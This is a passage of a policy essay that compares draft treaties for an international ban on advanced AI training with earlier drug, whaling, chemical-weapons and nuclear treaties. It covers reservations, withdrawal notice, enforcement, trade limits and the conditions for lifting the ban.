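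The drug and whaling cases are most useful for the parts of an AI ban that do not depend on what is banned. Any treaty needs rules on who may leave, how soon, and who may grant an exception, and governments that want to escape will look for the weakest of them. The differences between these cases and AI mostly make the erosion of an AI ban more dangerous. Governments had decades to notice that the cannabis and whaling bans were weakening, and they could live with the result, which might not be true of AI.

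## Treaty clauses that could slow erosion of an AI ban

The drafters of an AI ban can decide what a government must do to escape it, though they cannot make governments want to keep it. They choose whether a state may join with an exception, how long it must wait before leaving, and who may change the limits. Bolivia, Norway, Japan, Canada and the American states each got around an older treaty in a different way. Several groups have published texts or outlines for an AI agreement, and these older cases are a good test of their wording.

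### The drafts so far

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under it would inspect data centres and update the limits. The main limit is on training, the computation that turns data into a working AI model. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, which some openly released models of 2025 had already exceeded, and would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

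MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers the same fifteen articles, none of which deals with reservations. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that its drafters were not well versed in international law, which may explain the gap.

Two other proposals are useful. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a shorter draft that would take effect after only two ratifications. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the ways such an agreement might end, assuming that the NATO countries and China sign it, but includes no treaty text.

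### Reservations and permits

Where a treaty has no rule on reservations, the lenient default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. A state may attach any reservation that does not defeat the treaty's purpose, and a party that does not object within twelve months counts as accepting it. The state usually becomes a member once one other party accepts the reservation. Bolivia faced a stricter rule under the drug treaty, which allowed a third of the parties to block its reservation by objecting.

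In the dispute over Iceland's whaling reservation, Norway relied on a special rule that an international organization decides on reservations to its founding treaty. MIRI's proposed coalition would probably count as such an organization, so Washington and Beijing could each reject a reservation from a state that left and wants to rejoin. One sentence in the AI treaty saying that the council decides on reservations would prevent a similar dispute.

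An AI ban could copy Article XXII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids reservations to the convention's articles and allows them to the technical annexes only if they are compatible with the convention's purpose. A similar clause in the drug treaty would have stopped Bolivia from rejoining with an exception for coca. But the treaty would still have conflicted with Bolivia's constitution, so Bolivia would probably have stayed out or gone back to breaking it.

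Trinidad and Tobago's experience supports the same conclusion. In 1998 it left a treaty that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, and immediately rejoined with a reservation barring complaints from prisoners sentenced to death. The committee found the reservation invalid the next year, and in 2000 the country left permanently. The mine treaty also forbids reservations, so Finland could not keep mines for its eastern border and stay a member.

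States can also write exceptions into national law. Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars reservations, but the law the US Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

A ban on reservations makes more sense for AI than for coca. Other states could tolerate Bolivia's exception because it applied only inside Bolivia, but an exception for a country with large data centres could defeat the whole agreement.

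MIRI's draft handles permits better than the whaling convention, which let Japan set its own research quotas and keep whaling for thirty years. Under Article IV of the draft, the technical body can permit training above the limit for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations, but either council member can veto a permit. An AI company would therefore have to persuade both governments that its research was harmless.

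### Objections and amendments

Norway exempted itself from the whaling moratorium by objecting within ninety days. MIRI's draft gives ordinary members no such right. The technical body proposes changes to the limits, and these changes bind everyone unless the United States or China vetoes them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

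The clause would therefore have stopped Norway, but it gives the two strongest members, the United States and China, a veto, which is more powerful than an objection. Norway's objection exempted only Norway, while a veto by either country would keep a limit from tightening for every member. A limit that stays the same weakens as methods improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after three years what took 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft also restricts the research behind these improvements, which should slow them, but the ban would still erode if the council could not agree to tighten the limit.

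The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoids this problem. Under Article 2(9), its members try for consensus on faster cuts but can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The decision binds every member, with no right to object. Members have used the procedure many times. A similar rule for whaling would have bound Norway to the 1982 moratorium, though Norway might then have left the IWC. The United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted on AI.

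Under Article XIV of MIRI's draft, full amendments need only the council's agreement. Other members may make suggestions, which the council can ignore. Bolivia's coca proposal would have failed under this system too, since the United States led the opposition to it. A small country that wanted a change would have to choose between leaving and disobeying.

### Notice and surrender

All three AI proposals let members leave, on terms that differ more than their similar wording suggests.

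| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Reason required | Conditions for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention (1946) | 6 months | None | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Extraordinary events | None |
| Mine treaty (1997) | 6 months, longer in wartime | Full explanation | None |
| Global compute cap (2023 draft) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | None |
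| MIRI's draft (2025) | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Give up or disable AI chips |
| Finke's proposal (2026) | 4 months | Extraordinary circumstances | Not specified |

Allowing withdrawal only after "extraordinary events" does little to stop a state from leaving, because that state decides whether they have happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia on missile defences, citing terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Japan's complaints about the IWC were decades old by 2018 and hardly extraordinary, but under such a clause nobody could have overruled Japan if it had said they were. A longer notice period would not have stopped Japan either, since it had wanted to hunt freely since 1982.

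North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows a more serious gap. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and needed to wait only one more day. Article X requires a departing state to notify the UN Security Council so that the Council can respond, but the Council did nothing to stop the exit. The article also does not require a state to return what it gained as a member. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed have not ended its programme. Many governments still consider the withdrawal invalid, but this has made no practical difference.

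Article XV of MIRI's draft is meant to close this gap. During the twelve months' notice, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face the draft's "Protective Actions", which range up to cyberattacks and air strikes on its data centres. An equivalent whaling rule would have required Japan to give up its factory ship before leaving, which would have defeated the purpose of leaving.

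The handover requirement is weak because a government that leaves to build superintelligence has every reason to refuse. The other members could perhaps force a small state to comply, but if the United States refused, China would have to accept the refusal or attack American territory, and a threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe. MIRI's researchers concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and mention stronger ones, such as switches that let each country shut down the other's chips.

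*AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a research group, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a rival would be able to switch off a country's new computing capacity, or the United States would build data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's centres without bombing its homeland. These arrangements are more credible than Article XV because they take effect before anyone wants to leave. But they would require each government to let a rival switch off part of its economy, and few governments would sign that unless they were already very frightened.

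MIRI and Finke propose very different notice periods for withdrawal because they worry about different countries. Finke worries that an outsider could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and he wants members to be free to withdraw in time to respond. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he proposes four months' notice. MIRI's researchers worry about the departing member, and want time to dismantle what it has.

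*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests how much time a notice period could add. In its scenario, two countries have paused AI development, and one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts after two years needs only 5.74 months. An honest follower that announced its restart at that point would catch up within about ten months of the announcement if it gave four months' notice, and would take up to eighteen if it gave twelve months' notice. The inputs are assumed, not measured. A notice period also does nothing about a state that restarts without announcing it, so its usefulness depends on inspections.

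### Breach and the American states

When Canada openly broke the drug treaties, the International Narcotics Control Board could only criticize it. Article XI of MIRI's draft treaty allows a much stronger response. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order it to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

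But the council acts by consensus, and neither Article III nor Article XI bars an accused member from voting on its own case, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against themselves. Each could also block the draft's surprise inspections of suspected sites, which both must approve. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention's, but those go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council votes to stop them within twelve hours. Adopting that rule would help a great deal, although no state is known to have ever requested such an inspection under the convention, perhaps for fear of inviting one in return. MIRI's draft partly compensates by letting each country rely on its own intelligence services.

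State laws like those that legalised cannabis in America would be a smaller problem for an AI ban. Article I covers each member's whole territory, but so did the drug treaties, and that did not stop Colorado. Article IX is more useful because it requires a national agency with penalties strong enough to deter researchers. The more important difference is that an AI ban would be easier to enforce. Washington could not police cannabis without local officers, but according to the account of Plan A, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can identify. Federal inspectors could visit those without help from a state's police, and under MIRI's draft Chinese inspectors would be there too. A state could still attract companies with tax breaks and lax rules, but a state licence would not stop the inspectors from finding a forbidden training run.

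Federalism can also narrow a treaty. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals to hurt her husband's lover. The Court reasoned that Congress had not clearly meant to take over ordinary local policing. An American law on AI would need to define its reach explicitly.

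### Trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries. A country that stayed out could still make the chemicals but lost much of its market, while poorer countries that joined could get help from a fund. Every country eventually joined. The trade limits were probably only part of the reason, because the industry had found substitutes and the fund paid for them. Even so, the economist Scott Barrett made the protocol a leading example of his argument, which Gan cites, that environmental treaties last when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply.

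MIRI's draft has a similar rule. Under Article VI, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, but requests from outsiders are refused by default. Chip-making equipment is controlled more tightly, even among members, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres that inspectors monitor.

The ban on sales to non-members would work on many countries, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company makes the machines they require. But China would oppose Taiwan joining as a state, and the ban, read literally, would then apply to the place where most AI chips are made. MIRI's researchers suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants. The treaty could adapt wording from Article 4(8) of the Montreal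 Protocol, which lets members trade with a non-member they have found to be in full compliance.

Trade limits would have done little to keep Japan in the IWC, since Japanese whalers sold their meat at home. A ban on selling whale meat to non-members would have hurt Iceland's whalers, who depended on Japanese buyers, more than Japan's. China is in a similar position to Japan because it is developing its own chip supply. A trade clause works better for bringing countries into a ban than for keeping the most important members in it.

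### Easy exits and hard exits

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) compares a right of withdrawal to insurance. A government unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join, and to accept demanding duties, if it can leave later. A dissatisfied member can also press for changes by threatening to leave. But members may leave as soon as the treaty becomes inconvenient, and others may doubt their promises from the start.

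The whaling convention made it fairly easy for states to opt out of its rules. The right to object kept Norway in the IWC, where it still faces criticism and reports its catches, but also let it go on hunting. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, by contrast, has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN replied that it could do so only if every other member agreed. North Korea is still a member but does not comply, so the lack of an exit achieved little beyond keeping it in the treaty.

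The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international AI treaty, has flexible principles and exemptions that made it easy to join. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, which cover most private companies' activities, to limit the treaty's effect.

Finke cites a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau of 86 agreements, about seven in ten of which required longer notice than the four months he proposes. He thinks a state is more likely to violate an AI agreement if it cannot lawfully withdraw, because he assumes that no one could shut down its chips. But he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battleships.

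The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed any member to end it for all members with two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and a naval race followed. Such a clause would still suit an AI ban, because a single defector could make the others' restraint pointless. A government tempted to leave would know from the start that its rivals would be free to build as well. However, a frightened rival might start building before the notice expired.

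Withdrawal terms need not be the same for every member. Most countries could not build superintelligence, so letting them leave easily would add little risk and might persuade more of them to join. Strict conditions matter for the few that could build it. MIRI's draft applies the same withdrawal article to all members, though its veto rules already treat the United States and China differently from the rest.

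### A ban with conditions for lifting

A ban meant to end needs a clause for ending it, and the drafts offer the least on this point. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that named the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. MIRI's researchers discuss some such conditions, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. But they left these out of the articles of their draft treaty, which has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years. In the discussion under *New report*, a forum post about the draft, readers disagreed over whether the treaty had an exit plan. One thought a governing body able to change the rules was enough.

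The whaling moratorium is a reason to doubt that. The IWC could also change its catch limits, but its promised review never led to a commercial quota, because lifting the ban required a three-quarters vote even once the scientific method was finished. MIRI's review conferences would have even less to decide, because under Article XIV they would only assess how the agreement is working.

Finke proposes the opposite default. His agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it for two more. Meanwhile, a new organization would write conditions for relaxing the limits, which the parties could accept or reject. If the IWC had used this rule, Japan alone could have ended the moratorium by refusing to extend it. Finke points out that companies confident that the agreement would expire would spend its final years preparing to race, and that lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

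Lifting the whaling ban too soon would have led to the deaths of some whales, but members could then have restored the zero limit. Members of an AI ban might not be able to restore it after lifting it, so the ban should stay in place if they deadlock. This rule will draw complaints like Japan's. Drafters could weaken those complaints by writing the test for lifting the ban before the research begins and naming the people who will apply it, which the IWC's members did not do in 1982.

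It is difficult to write a good test for when a treaty should relax its limits. Finke rates the absence of AI accidents as easy to verify but only moderately accurate, since systems that are safe under the limits may not be safe without them, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, but experts disagree about how to judge it. Finke also describes a possible test in which people are paid to attack an AI system for a fixed time. In the experiment he cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none of them defeated it in all ten test cases, but after the developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits because of bad evidence.

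Relaxing the limits in steps would reduce the harm from such a mistake. Finke proposes raising the ceiling on training gradually, which gives inspectors time to see what each increase produces. The IWC could have done something similar with small coastal quotas, but opponents of whaling saw any quota above zero as surrender.

The timing of the first review also matters. In Gan's example, inspections become too expensive to deter cheating after 18.9 months, because by then the follower could catch up so quickly. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months. The first review conference in MIRI's draft would meet after 36 months. Article VI of the draft lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would delay the point at which inspections stop deterring cheating. If the council waited until the first conference to use that power, the agreement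 might already be too costly to police.
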